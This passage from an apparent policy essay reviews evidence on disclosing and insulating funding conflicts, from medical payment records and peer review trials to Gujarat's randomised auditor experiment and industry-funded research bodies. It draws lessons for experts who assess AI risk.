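Disclosure could still do more good than harm if it led enough experts to refuse the money. Suppose the share of conflicted experts fell from 63% to 33%, as in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment, and everyone else was as reliable as the independent expert in the original calculation, who gives false reassurance on about 30 of every 100 dangerous systems. The average for the whole group would fall from about 55 before disclosure to about 48 afterwards, even if every remaining conflicted expert exaggerated more.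 If nobody refused the money, it would rise to about 65. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the effect of a disclosure rule depends heavily on whether experts can afford to turn the money down.

### From one client to a public that includes rivals

A paid adviser in these experiments spoke to one person and earned more if that person made a mistake. An AI expert usually writes for many readers and gets the same salary or grant whatever any one reader believes. The expert may still want to please the funder, but has less to gain from each exaggeration than the paid adviser did.

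Readers of a published paper should also feel much less pressure to comply, because they form their opinions in private and the author will rarely find out what they decided. The pressure could return when a company's scientist briefs a minister in person, or when an evaluator reviews a friend's work. The dice experiments suggest having someone else send the disclosure before the meeting and making the decision after the expert has left.

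However, Sah and Loewenstein note that people tend to give more biased advice when they feel distant from those who receive it. Someone may find it easier to slant a report for thousands of strangers than to mislead a colleague face to face.

Rivals could make up for this by telling the public when an expert exaggerates. Cain and colleagues (2011) gave some people advice from two advisers, only one of whom had a conflict, and those people put less weight on the conflicted advice. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that the second opinion had this effect only under nearly perfect conditions. People had to receive both opinions together and know which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased.

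Debates about AI risk rarely meet those conditions. A critic's reply may appear months after a company's report and reach different readers. The critic may also depend on a donor with firm views, so readers have no undisputed independent opinion to compare with the company's. A rival can also refute a benchmark score much more easily than a forecast of catastrophe, because the forecast may stay untested for decades.

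Experts also differ in how easily they can avoid a conflict. An outside evaluator can refuse a company's money, as METR does, and gain credibility by announcing it, but a company's own safety researcher would have to resign to avoid the conflict. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to change which contracts outside experts accept than what company employees write.

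## What disclosure has changed in medicine and economics

Laboratory experiments such as the one with coin jars are short and involve only a few dollars. Medical researchers have had to declare their interests for years, and since 2013 the US government has recorded what drug companies pay doctors. There is therefore evidence from medicine on how often authors leave payments out, whether readers notice declared payments, and whether doctors prescribe differently once the public can see who pays them.

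### The US payment records

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to tell the government what they give to doctors. The government publishes this information in a database called Open Payments, which covers payments since August 2013. It separates research payments from "general" payments such as consulting fees, speaking fees, travel and meals. More than 57% of US doctors received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026).

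Because the companies report the payments, anyone can check an author's declaration against the companies' reports. Without those reports, readers who see "no competing interests" have to take the author's word for it.

### How often authors leave payments out

Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors*, studied clinical trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2017. Their sample was 118 doctors, drawn from the 62 articles whose first and last authors were both doctors with usable records. In the three years that the journals' disclosure rules covered, 106 of these doctors received general payments, and 86 of those 106 (81%) failed to declare at least one company with a product broadly related to the trial.

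Some of the omissions may have been trivial, because the count gives the same weight to a forgotten lunch as to a hidden consulting contract. One author had received only $6.36 in total. The 23 best-paid authors' omissions are harder to excuse, because $3.0 million of the $6.3 million they received in total came from relevant companies that they did not declare.

Aryeh Abeles and colleagues were more lenient when they checked 150 rheumatology papers from 2019. They ignored research grants and travel, since researchers may need these to do their work. Even so, 118 of the 135 authors with relevant payments had omitted or understated them, according to MedPage Today's *Rheumatology Journals Rife With Faulty Conflict-of-Interest* (2023). Payments that were not declared at all totaled $5.2 million. Abeles and colleagues accept that some of the errors were honest mistakes and that the journals'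 instructions left room for interpretation.

Rates of omission vary widely across other audits. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers studies of a surgical implant, and *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers talks at a surgeons' conference. The lowest rate is in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covers studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease.

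| Work audited | Authors with payments | What their declarations left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in two leading journals, 2017 | 106 | 81% omitted at least one relevant company |
| Rheumatology papers, 2019 | 135 | 87% omitted or understated a payment |
| Pelvic mesh studies | 149 with more than $100 | 68% declared no conflict; another 13% made no declaration |
| Talks at a surgeons' conference, 2023 and 2024 | 165 with more than $10,000 | 50% declared nothing |
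| Bowel disease drug studies | 116 | 23% omitted some or all of their payments |

Part of the variation comes from what each audit counted. In the pelvic mesh studies, more than a third of the authors with payments had received between $100 and $1,000 and declared no conflict. In the bowel disease studies, 60% of the authors worked outside the United States, where payments are often harder to trace, so the audit may have missed some undisclosed payments.

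An audit's disclosure rate also depends on which authors it counts. The conference audit's finding that 88% disclosed large payments properly covers all 683 authors it examined, most of whom had no large payments to declare. Of the 165 who did, about half (82) declared nothing. Lexchin cites a systematic review that pooled such audits and found discrepancies for 66% of authors.

The share of money that goes undeclared can be much smaller than the share of authors who leave something out. *Behind the Paywall* audited two psychiatry journals and found that only 14% of the $4.54 million authors received was undeclared, though only 27 authors met the inclusion criteria.

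Outside the United States, auditors usually have less complete payment records to check disclosures against. One in four Australian authors in 120 drug trials had an undeclared payment, according to the University of Sydney's *Many Australian medical researchers not declaring conflicts of interest* (2022). The researchers relied on reports from companies in the drug industry's trade body, which leave out most meals and any payments from other companies. The figure is a share of all the authors, including those who received nothing, so it doesn't show that Australians are more honest.

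Open Payments has no equivalent for researchers who study technology companies, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to rely on incomplete public records when they audited social media papers. They estimated that only one in five papers had authors, reviewers and editors who were all independent of industry.

### How readers respond to a declaration

In a randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors respond to funding statements. They invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote abstracts of imaginary trials with high, medium or low methodological rigour. Each abstract either named no funder or named the US National Institutes of Health or a large drug company. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, 269 specialists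 in internal medicine each read three abstracts, which together covered every level of rigour and every type of funding.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. But they also rated company-funded trials lower, regardless of design. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren’t all compliant pharma drones* gives the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a response when the abstract named a company with the odds when it named no funder.

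| Doctor's response | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the trial as highly rigorous | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Had confidence in the results | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Was willing to prescribe the drug | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

An odds ratio of 0.68 means that if half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the abstract named no funder, about 40% would do so after learning that a company paid for the trial. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe drugs tested in company-funded trials as drugs tested in NIH-funded ones. In the company-funded abstracts, the lead author also had a financial tie to the company, so the experiment can't separate distrust of the funder from distrust of the researcher.

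NEJM's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, thought doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, disagrees, arguing that a trial can be large, randomised and blinded and still mislead. The company funding it may have chosen a weak drug for comparison or switched to a more flattering outcome, and it may never publish its failed trials. Readers often can't detect these choices even in a full article, so who paid for the trial is useful evidence of whether they were made.

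That makes some discount reasonable, but The Incidental Economist points out that doctors can't judge how large it should be from examples of company misconduct. The Cochrane review of drug trials gives a rough guide. If 76 of every 100 company trials favour the drug, compared with 60 of every 100 others, matching the others' rate would mean about a fifth fewer favourable company results. A fall from 50% to 40% in the share of doctors willing to prescribe is also a fifth. The doctors' discount therefore looks about right if bias explains the whole difference between the trials, but too large if part of the difference arises because companies fund trials of more promising drugs.

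Other doctors have taken less notice of funding. A randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure in the abstract had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists were critical of the drug industry but found a trial of a fictitious drug just as credible when they knew that a company had funded it. Psychiatrists with conflicts of their own, who received company money or visits from sales representatives, found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

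### What peer reviewers did with the information

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure on real papers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally keeps authors' conflict-of-interest declarations from reviewers. For more than three years, the researchers randomly assigned reviewers either to receive the declarations or to review without them. Most papers had at least one reviewer of each kind, so the researchers could compare opinions of the same work. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers.

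Seeing the declarations made no significant difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave papers an average of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who knew about the conflict scored them slightly higher, if anything. The journal's editors had previously said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was easily large enough to detect a difference that size.

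Inattention can't explain much of this, because 78% of the reviewers who received declarations and answered a later survey remembered seeing them. Reviewers also believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. When John and colleagues asked reviewers what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, the average answer was almost identical to the score they had given.

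Reviewers may not have seen the declared conflicts as serious, because the journal's form also asked about grants from governments, universities and charities. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared interests reported commercial funding. Reviewers gave those 115 an average score of 2.88 with the declarations and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.30, so a fall of 0.4 is unlikely even for these manuscripts.

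John and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found larger effects because doctors who read several abstracts in quick succession noticed that the funders differed, and may have given the answer they thought was expected. A reviewer, by contrast, usually has one paper and can study its methods in detail.

Nobody had told the reviewers how to respond to a conflict, for example by recommending rejection or examining the statistics more closely. John and colleagues propose that editors send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods. Their trial doesn't show whether disclosure influences editors, because the editors saw the declarations for every paper.

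### Whether doctors prescribe differently

Several US states had disclosure laws before the federal government did. Pham-Kanter and colleagues studied two of these laws in 2012 and found that few doctors switched from branded drugs to cheaper generics and prescription costs did not fall. But according to Medical Economics' *Disclosure of drug company payments to doctors has little effect on prescribing*, the payments were still hard to look up, so doctors had little reason to fear exposure.

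In 2009, Massachusetts introduced a law requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors, and it published the payments in a searchable database. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors in counties on either side of the state's borders before and after the law. Anything else that changed prescribing across the region should have affected both sides. They found that the law reduced prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, though the effect varied greatly between groups of doctors.

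Chao and Larkin studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*. They estimated that in the two years after the law took effect, 2,719 Massachusetts doctors wrote over 135,000 fewer prescriptions for drugs that companies were promoting, or about two fewer per doctor each month. Prescriptions for generic drugs did not change significantly. Some doctors did not respond to the law at all, which led Chao and Larkin to suggest that bans might be necessary, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

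These studies support deterrence more strongly than the earlier null result counts against it, because the Massachusetts payments were easier to find. But the state also had a code of conduct for drug companies, so disclosure may not explain the whole effect. A fall in prescriptions also doesn't prove that patients received better care, since some may have gone without a drug they needed.

The evidence on the federal law is more limited. *The Impact of Physician Payment Sunshine Act on Physician Prescribing Behavior* compares six north-eastern states where public disclosure was new with three that already had their own disclosure laws. After the federal law took effect, claims for branded drugs under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, fell by 8% in the six states relative to the other three. Spending on those drugs fell by 13%. The researchers had only one year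 of data from before the law, so they could not check whether the two groups of states had been on the same trend.

Lexchin writes that there is no evidence that Open Payments, the federal database, has changed how doctors prescribe. The Medicare study is some evidence that it has, but he is right that the case is weak. The Massachusetts results may not apply nationally, because doctors in other states may respond differently.

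### Whether companies still pay

Disclosure seems to have discouraged small payments more than large ones, perhaps because doctors are less willing to appear in a public record for a small sum. According to Lexchin, the share of doctors receiving industry money fell in every specialty between 2014 and 2018, but the total value stayed roughly the same except in primary care. Payments shrank for doctors who received less than $50,000 a year and stayed the same or grew for those who received more.

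Drug and device companies paid doctors, other medical professionals and teaching hospitals a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. About $9.5 billion went to research and $3.92 billion to general payments. Deborah Marshall, a radiation oncologist who studies these payments, told The Hospitalist that there had been "no sea change" in relations between doctors and industry since the payments database began.

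Payments might have risen faster without disclosure, so a rise doesn't prove that disclosure failed. *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, which discusses payments to surgeons, cites research linking mandatory disclosure in the United States to declines in the number and total value of payments, but says the causal effect is hard to isolate. Companies may also change their spending for reasons unrelated to publicity, such as a drug launch.

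### How economists and the public judge conflicted research

Economists adopted disclosure later than doctors. In 2012 the American Economic Association, their main professional body in the United States, responded to criticism of conflicts of interest with a new rule. Naked Capitalism's *Bloomberg News Joins the Inside Job Team* (2012) says the rule required economists to disclose their funding when they presented papers or made public statements.

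The blog Naked Capitalism called disclosure in economics better than nothing but insufficient. It argued that economists who disclose past clients would still want more work from them, and that the people who choose papers for journals and conferences can have conflicts of interest too.

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) report a randomised survey of economists and a representative sample of the US public. They found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average. They counted financial, professional and ideological stakes as conflicts.

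Barrios and colleagues also estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than one without a conflict. The two figures are consistent if readers already suspect some conflicts when they see no declaration. Suppose they value an unconflicted paper at 100 and a conflicted one at 61. A 28% drop to 61 must start from about 85, which is how they would value a paper they thought had roughly a 40% chance of a conflict. Undisclosed conflicts would therefore also reduce readers' trust in honest economists.

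Trust in a paper depended heavily on the details of the conflict. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that trust fell by about half when survey respondents learned that a company had supplied the data and had the right to review the results. Learning that the supplier had waived that right raised trust by 12%. Respondents also trusted a paper less when they learned the size of a payment, $400,000 in the survey. A declaration that mentions only "industry support" omits details that affect readers' trust.

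Barrios and colleagues compared finance economists with economists who study competition between companies. ProMarket reports that each group discounted a conflicted expert from the other field more heavily than one from its own. If AI researchers behave the same way, they may be too lenient towards colleagues with company funding, even though they are best placed to check the work.

These results have the same weakness as Kesselheim's experiment, because respondents reacted to short descriptions in a survey. The reviewers in John and colleagues' trial also said that conflicts mattered, but disclosure did not change the scores they gave real papers.

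### What witnesses must tell Congress

The US House of Representatives' "Truth-in-Testimony" rule requires experts and other witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and list any federal grants or contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. They must also list related payments from foreign governments. The rule covers money that went to any organisation the witness represents, and requires the amount and source of each payment (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025).

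The rule does not require witnesses to disclose money from private companies or philanthropies. At a hearing on AI and jobs, an economist would have to declare a $50,000 federal grant on the subject but not a $5 million grant from an AI company. Witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. An economist on the AI company's advisory board would therefore have to disclose that position, but one who only owned shares in the company would not have to disclose them.

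Timing weakens the rule further. Committees should publish the statements at least 24 hours before the witness appears, if practicable, but may publish them up to a day afterwards, when members may have finished their questions. A committee could close the gap on company money without waiting for the whole House, because committees may set stricter requirements.

### What researchers learned from the records

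Disclosure in medicine has been more useful to people who study conflicts of interest than to readers of individual papers. Researchers have used Open Payments to examine the finances of journal peer reviewers, whose interests are rarely published. They have also compared payments with prescriptions. Nearly four in five US neurologists who prescribe multiple sclerosis drugs had received industry money, and those who had were more likely to prescribe the payer's drugs. The link was stronger when the payments were larger, more recent or sustained, according to *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* (2025).

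Another study looked at cancer treatments that guidelines advise against or that offer poor value. Patients whose doctors had received industry payments were more likely to get some of these treatments, but not others (Healio, *Industry payments to physicians spur use of low-value drugs*, 2023). In both studies, companies may simply have paid doctors who already favoured their products.

The journals' own declarations could not have supported this research, because they cover only people who publish, and the audits show that many of those people omit payments. Open Payments works because the law requires the payer to report, whether or not the recipient remembers the payment or considers it relevant. Companies still make large payments, however, and reviewers who see them declared may score a paper the same as they would have without the declaration.

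## Whether firewalls and pooled funds have protected findings

Public records such as Open Payments show who pays an expert, but they don't remove the payment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors of randomly selected factories, then measured whether the auditors became more honest. Because the factories were selected at random, this experiment is the strongest evidence that such a change can work. The rest of the evidence comes from the histories of individual funds, some of which protected researchers from their funders while others only appeared to.

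### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

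The old system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four parts:

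- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

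Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, yet 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

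The new system cut these false reports by 80%, to about 5% of readings. But about 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at plants that had not chosen it, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Higher pay alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money it earned under the new system on better measurements at all the plants it audited.

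Factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

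A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The fall in false reports doesn't depend on this argument, because it is based on how often auditors misreported compliance.

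### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pool from the effects of random assignment, repeat measurements or pay for accuracy. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors paid a fixed fee would still compete to be lenient. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the factory. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

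There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but did not jump at the other plants. Since every plant in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, something else that changed that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. After engineers rechecked a reading at a plant under the old system, the audit firm became more accurate at other such plants, perhaps because it realised that someone might check there too.

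The results therefore don't show that pooling money is enough. A body such as the proposed AI Assessment Fund could copy Gujarat's random assignment and central payment and still fail if nobody repeated the assessors' tests.

Honest reports also matter more when someone acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo and colleagues for the research funder 3ie, describes a parallel test that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

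The experiment did not test whether factories would pay into a pooled fund, or stay in it after a bad report, because the researchers had raised the money themselves.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, takes money from the companies whose products it studies. In 1977, US law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their exhaust fumes. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had poor relations, and each side produced research to defend its position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, writes that the EPA and the companies set it up in 1980 to produce research that both could trust.

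The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the board's members. The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. The research committee chooses studies through open competition, and a separate review committee examines the results. The institute can inspect all the underlying data. It publishes every study, whatever the result, with a commentary by the review committee.

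Sponsors still influence which topics are studied. They advise on a research plan every five years, and Greenbaum describes the plan as responding to their needs. The firewall therefore protects studies once they have started, but it does less to protect questions that neither the government nor the companies want to ask.

*Air Quality Standards*, a 1980s review by the GAO, which audits US government spending, examined the institute's internal controls and the credibility of its research. The institute had then completed only four of 49 projects, so it had not yet faced its most important test.

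### The air pollution reanalysis

In the 1990s, two studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Six Cities study, led by Harvard researchers, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using data from the American Cancer Society followed 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference.

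In 1997 the EPA used these studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results. Some demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute limited the sponsors' influence. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions at the start. A different panel, drawn from the institute's review committee, reviewed the team's work, and the original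 researchers published their comments in the same volume.

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. They found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. They calculated an increase in death rates of 28% for Six Cities (originally 26%) and 18% for the American Cancer Society study (originally 17%).

The team then tested whether the link would disappear under different statistical methods. They added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as marital status and physical activity, and built their own set of air quality measurements for the larger study. The link remained, but it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school. The review panel cautioned that no single study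 of this kind could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

Vehicle makers supplied about half of the institute's money, yet the reanalysis upheld findings that industry groups had attacked. That is good evidence that the firewall worked. But the EPA supplied most of the other half and had based its new limits on the same studies, so a reader who distrusted the EPA could suspect bias in the opposite direction. The institute's best protection may have been that its two main funders wanted different results. Either could object if the other interfered, and a team that neither had chosen had access to the data.

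### The institute's position in 2025 and 2026

That protection weakens if the funders come to want the same answer, or if one of them leaves. Both still fund the Health Effects Institute. According to its annual report, its research sponsors in 2025 included the EPA and 19 vehicle and engine makers, with further support from the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil. The Health Effects Institute published eight new research reports from its main programme that year.

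In September 2025 the EPA awarded the Health Effects Institute $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists agency funding of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, so the new grant is 40% smaller even before inflation. The award record includes "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the government goals the grant is meant to serve. The rules for choosing and reviewing studies are unchanged, and independent experts assess every application.

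Further cuts are possible, as the EPA (2026) proposed reducing its own funding by 52%, to $4.2 billion, in its budget request for 2027. Congress decides the final budget, and the institute may keep its grant, but the request shows how a public funder can become less reliable for reasons unrelated to any particular finding.

The EPA has also changed its position on fine particles. It tightened the limit in 2024, and the Health Effects Institute announced that robust evidence supported the new standard. That announcement comes close to the kind of policy position Greenbaum says the institute avoids. The agency later asked a federal court to strike the standard down, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (*Trump’s EPA Abandons Defense of National Soot Standard That Saves Lives*). Another campaign group, the Environmental Health Project, has since welcomed a court ruling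 that it says defended the standard.

In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because the estimates were too uncertain (ABC News, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*, 2026). If the EPA now sees less value in evidence of harm, the institute can no longer count on it to offset the companies' influence, and its committees would have to resist pressure from both funders.

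### The tobacco industry's research bodies

The American tobacco industry set up a research body that appeared formally independent. In January 1954, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to fund research into smoking and health with advice from scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The body later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society.

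A board of outside scientists reviewed ordinary grant applications to the council, and many of the researchers who received grants did sound work. The council influenced the field mainly through its choice of topics. Much of the money went to basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop, which rarely tested whether cigarettes caused them. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists who held the council's grants in 1989, nearly all who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. Even so, the companies could cite the research as proof that they were still looking for the truth, while publicly denying that the case against cigarettes was settled.

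The council also funded "special projects" that industry lawyers chose and its scientific board did not review in the usual way. Some were meant to produce helpful evidence or expert witnesses for lawsuits. In 1995, Lisa Bero and colleagues described the lawyers' role, after internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson became public.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, repeated this design as concern about second-hand smoke grew. Deborah Barnes and Bero examined its grants in 1996. Outside scientists reviewed most of the projects, about 70% of which dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco company executives approved a smaller group of "special-reviewed" projects themselves. Almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke, and almost two-thirds went to researchers who had worked with the industry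 before, compared with none of the projects that outside scientists reviewed.

The special projects were also more likely to support the industry's position that second-hand smoke was not harmful. A selection effect could explain this even if no one falsified results. Most of the centre's grants went through real peer review, but that did not prevent this pattern on second-hand smoke, the one subject the funders cared about.

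The industry agreed to close both bodies in its 1998 settlement with US states, more than 40 years after the arrangement began. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had used the council to do so.

### The alcohol trial

Having a public agency administer company money doesn't guarantee independence either. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial was meant to settle whether a daily drink protects the heart. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to randomly assign about 7,800 people to have roughly one drink a day or abstain, and to follow them for several years. Five alcohol companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Diageo and Heineken, pledged about two-thirds of the trial's cost of about $100 million.

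The companies gave their money to the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private funds for the agency. The foundation was supposed to keep the donors away from the scientists. But the *New York Times* reported in March 2018 that officials and scientists had courted the companies before the money reached the foundation. At meetings in 2013 and 2014, they presented the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was good for health.

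An NIH working group confirmed that staff at the agency's alcohol institute had sought industry money in breach of its rules and had hidden some of their contacts from colleagues. The staff had also favoured one research team before the official competition for the grant, so other qualified scientists had little chance even though the process looked open.

The group also criticised the trial's design. The trial was large enough to detect a benefit for the heart, but too small and too short to reliably detect an increase in cancer. It could have found that a daily drink was good for people while missing one of the main ways alcohol harms them. The lead investigator defended the trial's scientific integrity, but the choice of what to measure would have favoured the companies even if every measurement had been accurate.

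The NIH stopped the trial in June 2018, a few days after Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its support. Only 105 people had enrolled. The foundation could not protect the research because the funders had learned what the trial would test, and probably who would run it, before they paid. The timing of OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was safer, since experts had already reviewed the first projects it supported.

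### Italy's charge on drug promotion

A levy requires companies to contribute, so nobody has to persuade them with a promising design. Under a 2003 law, drug companies in Italy pay 5% of their spending on promoting medicines to doctors, excluding staff costs, into a fund at the Italian Medicines Agency. About half of the fund is for independent research, drug safety and information. The rest helps patients get drugs for rare diseases and promising drugs that are not yet on the market.

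The agency announces the subjects it wants studied, and researchers at public and nonprofit institutions apply. In the early rounds, the agency's research committee drew up a shortlist, and panels of Italian and foreign experts then judged the full proposals. The agency gave priority to questions that companies had little reason to pay for, such as how competing drugs compare. It supported about 150 studies in its first three rounds, from 2005 to 2007.

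The fund made possible trials such as TAILOR, which compared erlotinib, a newer lung cancer drug, with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy, in 222 patients whose tumours lacked the mutation that makes erlotinib most effective. The results, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2013, showed that patients who took docetaxel lived for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 5.4 months for those who took erlotinib. A company selling erlotinib would have had little reason to pay for that comparison.

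The ShortHER trial tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab could replace the usual year. It did not show that the shorter course was as effective, though fewer patients on it had heart problems. A successful result would have sharply cut the drug's sales, so this was another trial that its maker was unlikely to fund.

These trials are among the programme's best-known successes, so they don't show how it performed as a whole. The main complaint has been about delay. The agency called for proposals regularly at first, but later calls were irregular, with gaps of several years, so researchers could not rely on the next round even though companies had to keep paying. A levy protects a fund from the companies that pay into it, but the government can still leave the money unspent.

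### Britain's gambling levy

In April 2025 Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary contributions to research, prevention and treatment with a levy. Companies had been required to donate, but they could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to the charity GambleAware, which commissioned treatment and research. The charity said it was independent of the industry, but its critics did not trust research and services that depended on gambling companies' goodwill. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking GambleAware's money.

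Under the levy, companies pay a fixed share of what they keep from customers after paying out winnings. Online betting companies and online casinos pay 1.1%, betting shops and physical casinos pay 0.5%, and some smaller sectors pay less. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. It gives half to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, decides who receives the research money.

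The levy has made the money more predictable and taken grant decisions away from a charity that had to keep its donors willing to give. It is too early to tell whether research has become more critical of the industry or more useful. A rise in critical findings would be hard to interpret, because researchers who once refused gambling money may now apply, which would change who does the research as well as who pays for it.

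The change has also caused disruption. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026, and charities that had relied on it warned of gaps in their services while public bodies took over. Ministers can change the levy's rates and how they divide it, subject to Parliament's approval. The government also collects billions of pounds a year in gambling taxes, so it has its own financial interest in the industry.

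### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases on four features that could explain why some funds protected their findings.

| Case | Who chose the researchers or auditors | Who set the question | Could payers withdraw? | Who checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
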